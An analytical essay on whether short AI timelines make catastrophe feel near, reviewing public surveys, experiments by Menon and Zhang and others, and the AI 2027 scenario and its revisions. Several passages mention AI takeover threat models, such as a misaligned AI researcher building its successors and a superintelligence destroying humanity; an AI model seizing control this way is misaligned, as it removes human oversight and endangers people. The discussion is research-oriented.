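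Premise 1, that forecasters expect transformative AI soon, is therefore only partly true. AGI within a few years is a serious forecast made by well-informed people, and recent progress has made it more credible, but it is the view of one camp. The dates given by the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute are more than twenty years apart.

### The dates that the public gives

*High-level machine intelligence*, a 2019 paper from the research organisation GovAI, asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that such intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. It defined the term as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

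GovAI then fitted curves to these answers, as other researchers had done for an earlier survey of AI experts. The curves reached a 50% chance in 2026 for the public and in 2061 for the experts. The experts' definition was stricter because it required machines to be better than all humans, not just the median one. GovAI doubted that this explained the 35-year gap, partly because a pilot study with a different definition also produced early dates. Americans with a computer science or engineering degree gave a median probability of 50% by 2028, only slightly below everyone else.

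In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the Sentience Institute asked Americans how many years away they thought AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence were, as part of its nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The median answers were 2 years for AGI and 5 years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The institute also describes these as the most common answers.

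Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported similar expectations. The institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

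In both 2023 and 2025, a typical American expected something like AGI in about two years and something like superintelligence in about five. The surveys used different terms, so this comparison is loose. But if people had specific dates in mind, their estimates should have shrunk by two years between the surveys. People may have used "two years" and "five years" to mean "soon".

Sweden looks completely different. Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed 1,026 people between June and October 2024, from a random sample of 4,046 adults. They first asked whether AI would lead to a development at all, and asked when only if the person said yes. Their abstract has people placing AGI more than 20 years away, but the detailed results show something else:

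| Development | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | More than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI performs all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

Few Swedes put either development more than 20 years off, and most thought it would never happen. Among the minority who expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans, the median answer was 11 to 15 years. A short timeline has little relevance to a public that mostly doesn't expect the development to happen at all.

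The 2026 expert survey also asked members of the public when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. This reverses the usual pattern, in which Americans give earlier dates than experts.

### Definitions and guesses

These contradictions may arise because many people have no date in mind until an interviewer asks for one, and then base their answer on the question's wording.

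The AIMS survey did not define AGI or superintelligence, so that respondents could use their own understanding. In 2023, 34% thought AGI already existed, and 24% thought superintelligence did. These respondents may have been thinking of ChatGPT or a chess program. For them, the technology has already arrived without a catastrophe, so its arrival date gives them no reason to think one is coming soon.

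Vague terms cannot fully explain the short timelines, however. The Future of Life Institute described expert-level and superhuman AI to its respondents and still got early dates. Years earlier, GovAI gave its respondents a precise definition and also got early dates.

The form of the question probably matters as much. The AIMS survey asked in how many years people thought the first AGI would be created, which presupposes that somebody will create it. Only 2% said nobody would, and the figures for human-level AI and superintelligence were 4% and 3%. The Swedish survey offered "will not" as one of two equal answers, and 72% chose it. Swedes and Americans may well differ, and the Swedish question set a high bar by asking about all types of jobs, but national differences alone can't explain such a large gap.

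The Swedish answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. More people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans (28%). Both could be consistent, since a superintelligent machine might still be worse than humans at some jobs, such as plumbing, but people more likely judged each statement by how plausible it sounded. "Beyond human control" is familiar from films, while "all types of jobs" prompts people to think of a job that a robot could not do.

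People can guess at percentages too. Many choose something near 50% when they have no idea, which could partly explain GovAI's median of 54% for the next ten years. Guessing can't explain everything, since the same respondents raised their answers to 70% and 88% for later dates. They did expect machines to become more capable over time, but the survey gives little reason to think they had 2028 in mind as a year when their lives would change.

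Polls that find short public timelines don't necessarily show that people hear short forecasts and believe them, as premise 2 says. In the survey published in 2019, Americans gave dates decades earlier than experts did at the time, so they could hardly have learned those dates from expert forecasts. They may have got them from films, advertisements or company leaders, or made them up on the spot.

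The 2027 forecasts have since reached the press. On 19 November 2026, nine days after the AI Futures Project's update, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported in Nextgov that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. All the public surveys above came earlier, so they can't show whether this news changed anyone's expectations.

### Short timelines before widespread alarm

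Expecting transformative AI soon was not enough to alarm most Americans in the late 2010s. In GovAI's survey, the median respondent thought it slightly more likely than not that machines would outperform the typical person at almost all work within ten years. Only 34% expected the result to be harmful overall, and 12% thought it could be extremely bad, possibly leading to human extinction. The 73% figure for concern about human survival came years later, in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

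Those two questions are too different to measure how much opinion changed. A person can be concerned about something they do not expect, so the Quinnipiac question was easier to say yes to. In 2023, 52% of AIMS respondents were already concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race, which suggests much of the rise came before 2026.

Opinion about the speed of AI has moved even less than it seems to have. In the AIMS survey, 49% thought that AI development was too fast. In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported 64% in an AP-NORC poll. But 19% of the 2023 respondents were uncertain, and almost nobody in the 2026 figures was. Leaving out the uncertain answers raises the 2023 share to about 60%:

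49 / (49 + 30 + 2.5) ≈ 0.60

where 30 is the percentage who thought the pace was fine and 2.5 the percentage who thought it was too slow. Most of the apparent increase could come from how the two polls handled people who weren't sure.

People who think that near dates create urgency can argue that ten years is not very near and that a 50% probability is a weak belief. They can also point out that the typical American answer fell from about eight years to between two and five by 2023, while concern apparently grew. This trend fits their view, but ChatGPT was released in the meantime, and prominent AI researchers began warning publicly about extinction. Either could have made people both more worried and more inclined to give a nearer date.

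The surveys are evidence against the stronger claim that expecting transformative AI soon is enough to make catastrophe feel near. Many people already gave near dates for transformative AI years ago, when far fewer treated AI as a danger to humanity.

### Date of arrival and date of harm

All of these surveys, apart from the Swedish question about machines beyond human control, asked when a kind of AI will arrive and not when it might do harm. Mowshowitz lists six different things that people mean when they talk about AI timelines:

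- the time until an AI has particular capabilities
- the time until it has some impact on the physical world
- the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome
- the time until AI has taken over AI research and development
- the time until AIs are visibly in charge
- the time until everyone is dead

Some forecasters expect the danger to come soon after transformative AI arrives, so an arrival date in 2027 would put the danger at almost the same time. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (make it reliably do what people intend), and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

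Metaculus users, by contrast, expect general AI around 2030 but give only a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Their median forecast for the human population at that point is 8.79 billion. They do expect upheaval at work, with only 39.7% of the US population employed, compared with about 60% in recent years. Far fewer people answered these questions than the ones about when AGI will arrive, with 168 forecasting extinction and 28 forecasting employment. Forecasters also have little incentive to give extinction a high probability, because nobody could collect points for predicting it correctly.

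The chance of catastrophe from AI arriving by a given date is roughly

P(catastrophe) = P(arrival by that date) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

Metaculus forecasts give a 50% chance of general AI by late 2030 and a 1% chance of extinction within five years of its arrival. For someone who accepts both numbers, the chance that general AI arrives by late 2030 and extinction follows within five years is 0.5%. If that person became certain that general AI would arrive by then, the risk would rise only to 1%. For someone who thinks AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrives, the same change would raise the risk from 20% to 40%. A shorter timeline should therefore alarm people mainly if they already think advanced AI is dangerous.

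The formula also leaves out the delay between arrival and harm. A person can expect AGI in two years but think that any disaster would take decades, because AI would first have to gain control of armies, factories and power supplies. A survey about arrival would count that person as having a short timeline, even though they don't think a catastrophe is near. Researchers have to ask about the harm itself to find out when people expect it, as Rethink Priorities did when it asked Americans about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

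## Experiments that change the forecast date

Researchers can test whether a near forecast date makes people worry more by randomly assigning them to read either a near date or a distant one. Because the assignment is random, any reliable difference in worry should come from the date.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the date in forecasts of transformative AI and found that nearer dates did not make people more worried. But the harm in those forecasts was unemployment. No published experiment appears to have varied the date of an AI catastrophe.

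### Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The text gave the year as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no date.

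Participants then estimated when automation would reach their own job and other people's jobs, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for government responses, including retraining workers, limiting automation, funding more AI research and paying everyone a universal basic income.

The dates were far enough apart for any effect of nearness on worry to show. In the logarithmic model of felt time, with *a* at 0.1, a harm two years away has a weight of 0.83 and one 36 years away has 0.22. If worry followed these weights, people who read "2026" should have been far more worried than those who read "2060".

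In the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), Menon and Zhang report that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the three forecasts did raise concern about unemployment somewhat.

| Outcome | Any date compared with no date | Nearer dates compared with later ones |
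|---|---|---|
| Expected date of automation | Somewhat sooner | Little change |
| Concern about job loss | Modest increase | No general increase |
| Support for government responses | No effect | No general increase |

Even the modest increase in concern may have had nothing to do with the forecast date, because the texts also included a long list of professions that experts expected automation to reach. A nurse who had never thought AI could do nursing might worry more after reading that list, whatever the forecast year.

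### The result for 2060

Accounts of the experiment contradict one another about how the forecasts affected worry. UC Merced first reports that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, then that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* goes further, claiming that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

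The confusion is between two comparisons. Comparing the 2060 group with the control group shows whether the 2060 forecast worried people more than no forecast did. To learn whether a nearer date worries people more than a later one, researchers have to compare the 2026 group with the 2060 group. The first difference can be statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce, even when the second is not.

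The invented numbers below show how this can happen. They assume four groups of 610 people and measure worry in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference in worry | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 − control | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 | Yes |
| 2030 − control | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |
| 2026 − control | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |
| All three dates − control | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 | Yes |
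| 2060 − 2026 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 | No |

In this example, only the 2060 forecast differs significantly from the control, but the data are not good evidence that it worried people more than the 2026 forecast did. All three forecasts have almost the same effect, and the 2060 result is just past the significance threshold. Testing three groups against a control also makes a false positive more likely. Even if no forecast had any effect, the probability of at least one significant result could be as high as 14% (1 − 0.95³).

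UC Merced reports that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than people who read about distant ones. This agrees with the abstract and leaves ScienceBlog's version without support. The "slightly more anxious" remark most likely describes the small effect of reading any forecast. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have stood out because it sounded more credible, but that result may not need a special explanation.

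### How much the job-loss experiment can rule out

A result of "no significant difference" is informative only if the study was large enough to detect one. With about 610 people in each group, a comparison between two dates has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, and its margin of error is about ±0.11 standard deviations. Survey weighting would make the comparison slightly less precise.

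For comparison, "tomorrow" felt 0.98 standard deviations nearer than "next year". If moving the forecast date of automation from 2060 to 2026 had changed worry by just a fifth as much, Menon and Zhang would very probably have detected it. They would have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations more often than not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the date has no large effect on worry about jobs, but only weak evidence against a small effect.

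"2026" may not have been news. In GovAI's earlier survey, Americans gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2026. People who already expected it by then would have had no reason to worry more when they read that experts agreed. But GovAI also cites a survey by Walsh (2018) in which readers of a news article about AI gave it an even chance by 2039, and 2026 would have been news to them.

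The objection might explain why a near date failed to alarm people, but it can't easily explain their response to the 2060 text. If most Americans already expected AI by 2026, reading that their jobs were safe for another three decades should have left them less worried than the control group. Instead, the 2060 text was the only one that significantly raised worry.

A more serious weakness is that Menon and Zhang could randomly assign what people read but not what they came to believe. Readers of the forecasts expected automation only somewhat sooner than the control group did. If two texts with dates 34 years apart move people's own expectations by a year or two, comparing their readers reveals little about someone whose forecast has moved by decades.

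Near-term forecasts may be especially hard to change. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, showed people expert forecasts of how many jobs generative AI would replace. In Japan, people whose forecasts for the next year were ten percentage points below the experts' raised them by only about 0.3 points on average. People revised their longer-term forecasts more.

The outcomes that UC Merced lists also don't include felt distance. Perhaps 2026 felt hardly nearer than 2060, which would count against premise 3, that a near date shortens felt distance. Or perhaps it felt much nearer but people were no more worried, which would count against premise 4, that shorter felt distance raises worry. The experiment tested both premises together, so it can't show which one failed.

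The survey also tested only the effect of reading a short text once. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey can't track how people's views change over time. Someone who sees "2027" in the news every week for a year might become more worried than someone who reads it once in a questionnaire, or might get used to it.

### From losing a job to losing everything

The biggest difference between this experiment and the claim about AI catastrophe is that the experiment concerns job loss. Worry about job loss should be unusually sensitive to dates. Someone who was 50 in 2024 will be 86 in 2060, so automation in 2026 could end their career but automation in 2060 could not. People also know unemployment from their own lives or those of friends, so the lack of experience that Weber saw as an obstacle with climate change doesn't apply. If a near date doesn't increase worry about job loss, it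 is hard to see why it would increase worry about a danger that nobody has experienced.

But the date could matter more for extinction than for unemployment. A near date for automation may seem manageable because a worker can retrain, find another job or live on savings, whereas nobody can recover from extinction. Extinction would also kill people's children, so a parent who wouldn't worry much about losing a job in 2030 might react very differently to a forecast of human extinction that year.

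Messages about the two dangers certainly don't work equally well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which jobs and children were the themes most likely to mobilise them. Existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests three reasons:

- People avoid thinking about their own death.
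- They underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling.
- The danger has no obvious connection to their own lives.

A near date might help with the last of these, because a parent can work out how old their child will be in 2030. It could make the first worse, because people who avoid thinking about death have more reason to look away from a forecast that puts it a few years away than from one that puts it after they retire. The message test compared themes, not dates, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

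### Information about automation

The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarises three earlier experiments by Zhang, which fit Menon and Zhang's finding that forecasts of automation don't change policy views. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies that prepare workers for it. It also did not reduce their opposition to globalization, which might have fallen if they had started to blame machines instead of trade for job losses.

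Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany. Most saw digital technologies and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. They gave a random group scientific information about automation's probable effects on the labour market, and this reduced concern. How people responded depended on what they already believed about the future of work.

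So Menon and Zhang's result can't simply mean that attitudes to automation are fixed. A likelier explanation is that people care more about what automation will do than about when. Arntz and colleagues changed what people expected automation to do, while Menon and Zhang changed only the forecast date. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Bringing other dangers closer

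Climate researchers have spent years trying to make climate change feel nearer, by describing its local effects or stressing that these effects have already begun. Powdthavee and colleagues review this work and conclude that making climate change feel closer in time or space may not be enough on its own to make people act. They cite a review by Maiella and colleagues (2020), which found that people who feel closer to climate change generally do more about it, although some studies found no link or the opposite. Much of this evidence is correlational, like the British survey.

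In an experiment with American parents, Powdthavee and colleagues kept the date at 2050 and varied who described that future. One group read a factual report on two possible futures, one with weak climate policies and one with strong ones. A second group read the same content as an AI-written letter from a stranger living in 2050. For the third group, the letter appeared to come from the parent's own child and included details such as the child's name, age and location.

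The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but did not detectably change their support for climate policies or their donations. Compared with the factual report, the stranger's letter changed support for a package of climate policies by −0.01 points (95% interval −0.20 to 0.18) and the child's letter changed it by −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14). Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did was 3 and 4 percentage points higher with the letters, but both intervals included zero. Exploratory results suggest that the letters also made the good future seem less likely, which may have cancelled some of their effect.

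These numbers are less certain because the main analysis, as planned in advance, included only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, about 68% of those who passed the quality checks. That left 659 parents in the report group but only 480 in the group with letters from their own child. If the groups began at about the same size, many more parents dropped out of the letter groups, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the climate. The experiment also measured distance with just two questions, neither of them about time. One was about whether climate change would mostly affect strangers, and the other was about how uncertain its effects were.

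In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured felt closeness more thoroughly. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. After participants answer questions about themselves, the system writes an opening that fits their answers and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In one experiment, people wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily life.

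In each experiment, a second group read an existing story on the same topic, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Effect of the personal story | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attacks (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) |
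| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Policy support, compared with reading a story | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

The two dangers seemed closer by almost the same amount, but support for action rose strongly for only one of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected larger effects for satellites because the topic is less partisan. Between the two experiments, they also replaced the two policy questions with seven sliders that left more room for answers to rise, so the change in questions may explain part of the difference.

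The effects were also larger among people who knew little about the topic. Among those least familiar with science funding, the personal story raised closeness by 0.55 and policy support by 0.32 compared with reading a story. For everyone else, closeness rose by 0.16 and policy support hardly changed. If the same is true of AI risk, making it feel close would have changed policy views more in 2022, when few people had heard much about it, than in late 2026.

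It is tempting to conclude that closeness caused the change in policy support wherever the two rose together. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated how much of the effect ran through closeness, but they warn that such estimates can't establish cause, because they assigned stories at random and not closeness itself. One of their own results shows why caution is needed. For science funding, compared with unrelated writing, the estimated effect through closeness was 0.33, but the total effect was only 0.10:

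0.10 = 0.33 + (−0.23)

So either something else about the personal story lowered support by 0.23, or the estimated effect through closeness is too high. The estimate would be too high if, for example, people who already cared about science funding were also more likely to rate it as close.

These experiments weaken the idea that making a risk feel closer reliably changes what people want done. They provide less evidence about worry. Ashkinaze and colleagues used "closeness" to mean how close a risk felt to the self, and a person can feel that satellites matter to their daily life without worrying about them. The main outcomes also did not include worry as an emotion.

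### A test with AI extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether messages about AI extinction risk draw attention away from present harms such as bias. To test whether short timelines make catastrophe feel near, researchers would have to keep the danger the same and change only its forecast date.

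Suppose every text says that some experts see a one in ten chance that AI will cause human extinction. One version adds that if this happens, it will probably be around 2030, and another says around 2060. Stating the overall chance matters because people might otherwise take "soon" to mean "likely". Experts disagree about AI timelines by decades, so both texts could be truthful if carefully worded.

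Half of the people who read each date would also write a personal story about the danger, as in the As-If Machine experiments. That would show whether a date has any effect that a vivid story doesn't. A fifth group would read about the same danger with no date.

A week before the experiment, researchers would ask participants when they expected advanced AI and what they thought was the country's most important problem. After participants had read the texts, the researchers would measure each step of the argument separately:

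1. **Belief:** when participants now think an AI catastrophe would happen, if it ever did, and how likely they think it is.
2. **Felt distance:** how far off it feels, using a line that participants can make as long as they like.
3. **Worry:** how worried they are now, and then, over the next two weeks, what has worried them each day. The daily messages should not mention AI.
4. **Priority:** which problem they now consider the country's most important, again without a list of answers.

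Half of the participants should rate their worry before felt distance and half afterwards, because fear can itself make an event feel closer.

The experiment would need to be much larger than Menon and Zhang's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people. If a near date raised worry by half a standard deviation, but only one reader in five accepted the date, the average difference would be 0.1, and each group would need about 1,570 people. Priorities are harder to study because so few people name technology. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people for each date. Five groups of 1,200 would meet both targets, since two groups would read each date, for a total of 6,000 participants.

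Researchers would then have to deal with people who didn't believe the forecast. Comparing only the believers would be a mistake, because people who accept a date of 2030 may have been more anxious about AI to begin with. A better method keeps everyone in the analysis and divides one average effect by another:

effect of one year of belief = (difference in worry between the date groups) / (difference in believed date between the date groups)

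If the 2030 text made people expect a catastrophe six years earlier than the 2060 text did, and raised worry by 0.06 standard deviations, each year earlier would raise worry by about 0.01 standard deviations. This method assumes that the texts affect worry only by changing when people expect a catastrophe. If the near date also made extinction seem more likely, the estimate would be too high, so the researchers would also need to ask people how likely they think extinction is.

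The pattern of results would show where the argument fails. If people moved their expected date but a catastrophe felt no closer, the results would count against premise 3. If it felt closer but they were no more worried, the results would count against premise 4. And if worry rose for two weeks while the same people still named prices or health care as the country's main problem, the near date would have had every effect its supporters hoped for except changing people's priorities.

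## Whether a near date is believed

A near date should make a danger feel close, but only to people who believe the date, and near dates may be harder to believe. Someone who hears that AI will take over most jobs in two years can look around the office and see little sign of it, but they can't check a forecast for 2060 that way.

Menon and Zhang suggested this may be why only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss in their experiment. But according to UC Merced, they acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts, and the 2060 result may have been chance.

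### Nearness against credibility

A simple model shows how big the difference in belief would have to be. Suppose that concern about a forecast depends on the share of people who believe it, b, and on the weight they give to something t years away:

concern = b × 1/(1 + 0.1t)

The weight comes from the logarithmic model of felt time. In March 2024, when Menon and Zhang ran their survey, 2026 was about 2 years off and 2060 about 36. The shares of believers below are invented for illustration.

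| Forecast | Years away | Weight | Share who believe it | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 0.83 | 10% | 0.083 |
| 2030 | 6 | 0.63 | 20% | 0.125 |
| 2060 | 36 | 0.22 | 60% | 0.130 |

With these numbers, the far forecast worries people most. It causes more concern than the 2026 forecast whenever more than about 3.8 times as many people believe it (0.83 divided by 0.22). A date in between can cause more concern than either. For example, if a third of readers had believed the 2030 forecast, concern would have been 0.21.

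In December 2026, a forecast for the end of 2027 has a weight of 0.91 and one for 2050 has a weight of about 0.29. The later forecast would cause more concern only if about 3.1 times as many people believed it.

The model assumes that people who reject a forecast feel no concern at all, which is unlikely. A reader who finds 2026 absurd may still expect automation in 20 years, which has a weight of 0.33. Counting the unbelievers' own expectations gives

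concern = b × (weight of the forecast date) + (1 − b) × 0.33

Concern is now 0.38 among people who read the 2026 forecast, 0.26 among those who read the 2060 forecast, and 0.33 among those who read neither. The near date again worries people more, even though only one reader in ten believes it.

A near forecast therefore doesn't backfire just because people find its date less credible. They would also have to conclude from the implausible date that the danger itself is overblown. Alternatively, the 2060 forecast might have convinced people that AI would take jobs at all, without changing when they expected it to.

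ScienceBlog reports that the 2060 forecast increased worry about losing a job within the next decade. This fits the second explanation better than the first, because people who had accepted 2060 as the date should have worried less about the next ten years.

American surveys also make it doubtful that people find near dates incredible, since the typical respondent in 2023 put AGI only two years away.

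### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, shows how people can respond to a near date outside an experiment. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants that order food in mid-2025 to superintelligence in 2027. In one ending people slow AI development down, and in the other the race continues and a superintelligence destroys humanity.

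Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to be concrete even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. They argue that describing a whole scenario raises questions people would otherwise miss, and that specific predictions let everyone check later who was right. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. The scenario therefore gave a large audience a near date and the vivid detail that Weber thought climate warnings lacked.

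But 2027 was the authors' modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and not their median, the date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The two can differ because many things could delay AI and few could speed it up much. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None of them is likely enough to belong in a most-likely story. If they are independent, however, the chance of at least one is

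1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The medians then moved later before moving earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland listed the changes to his and Daniel Kokotajlo's medians up to January 2026. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
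|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates are approximate, because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only that both had moved earlier by about a year and a half. They moved mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than the forecasters expected. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave AGI of this kind a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which brought the team back to roughly the year in the title.

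Part of the shift since April may come from the August decision to assume that nobody slows AI development. AI Futures Project admits that before then the forecasters had not thought much about whether to allow for government intervention, though some already assumed there would be none.

Naming dates did make the scenario testable. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared it with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario put the leap from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes

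21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

or from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they raised the estimate to 75% in July, and in August the project put it at 70–90%. A vague warning that AI was coming "soon" could not have produced such a correction.

### How the press and critics took the revisions

Newspapers presented the later forecast dates of January 2026 as an expert backing down. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called the forecast a "deadline". Both headlines make it sound as if the forecaster sets the schedule.

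AI Futures Project complained of two main errors in the coverage. Several outlets implied that the team had been confident about 2027, and several compared the year it had previously considered most likely with a new median or a new model result. According to the discussion under a copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team contacted the publications, but only one replied, and it denied any mistake.

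The second error mattered less than the first, because Kokotajlo's median forecast had still moved about two and a half years later in nine months. The newspapers were right about the direction and roughly right about the size. The first error was about confidence, and readers who think an expert was certain about 2027 have a good reason to stop listening when the expert names another year.

The team expected to revise its dates in both directions, as good forecasters should. If they knew that next month's evidence would lower their probability of AGI by 2030, they should lower it today. Someone at 40% who has an even chance of moving up to 60% must have an equal chance of moving down to 20%. But someone who read only the headlines would have seen the date move from 2027 to 2030 and back, which can look like guesswork.

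Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are returning to the 2027 date too quickly. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings about Anthropic, but later grew less comfortable with that position. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but its report contains no evidence about the next step, from an AI that excels at research to one that excels at everything. People with long timelines mostly doubt that step, because data from other fields may be hard to collect.

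Mowshowitz argues that, whoever is right, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens in 2027.

### When the date passes

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who focus on AI doom should pause and rethink if the world feels basically the same by January 2028. Its author calls this a collective "stop loss order", after an investor's instruction to sell a share if it falls below a certain price.

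The author worries that the danger will always seem to be growing and just around the corner, and compares this to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. The author's parents had lived through warnings of unbreathable air by the 1970s, overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012, and said "This again" to each new one.

The post also argues that alarm is useful when a house is burning and people need to get out at once, but that when a house sinks into quicksand over decades, frightened people wear themselves out long before the end. Its author accepts that AI is a real concern but thinks two decades of trying to scare people into action have had ambiguous results.

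A reply under the post objects that 2028 is the wrong test. Most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period and did not expect anything terrible by 2028, so a quiet 2028 would fit most of their forecasts.

An honest forecaster can also produce the "just around the corner" pattern. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the median wait is about 6.6 years, because 0.9 to the power 6.6 is about one half. After two years without AGI, the median wait is still 6.6 years, so the forecast date has moved two years later. To an outside observer, this looks the same as repeatedly postponing a failed prediction that the world will end.

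How much trust a forecaster should lose depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a reader gives equal trust to two groups, one of which puts a 50% chance on AGI by the end of 2027 and the other 2%. If 2027 passes without AGI, trust in the first group should fall to

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.98) ≈ 0.34

because that group gave a 50% chance to what happened and the other gave 98%. If the first group had been 95% sure, trust would fall to about 5%. This is why the newspapers' first error could do lasting damage. It would make a forecast that was always quite likely to miss look like a broken promise.

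The stop loss looks less likely to apply now than it did in 2025, since the AI Futures Project thinks progress has been fairly close to the pace in its scenario. Even if nothing terrible has happened by January 2028, capabilities may have changed a great deal, and people would then disagree about whether the world felt "basically the same".

Forecasters can also lose credibility through other people's mistakes. Partridge (2026), in *Market for doom*, dismisses warnings about AI and jobs by pointing to earlier failed predictions. In 1995, Jeremy Rifkin predicted that automation would put most of the world's workers out of work within a generation, but global unemployment is now about 5%. The column also cites Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*. These failures are a fair reason to be sceptical of confident predictions, but they are weak evidence about what current AI can do.

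### Research on false alarms

The usual fear is that false alarms teach people to ignore real ones, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus warns that exaggerated claims about AI may leave nobody listening when true AGI arrives.

Some evidence supports the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In laboratory experiments that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), people who had expected a painful shock that never came were less afraid at the next warning. False alarms may also contribute to deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of US tornado warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths.

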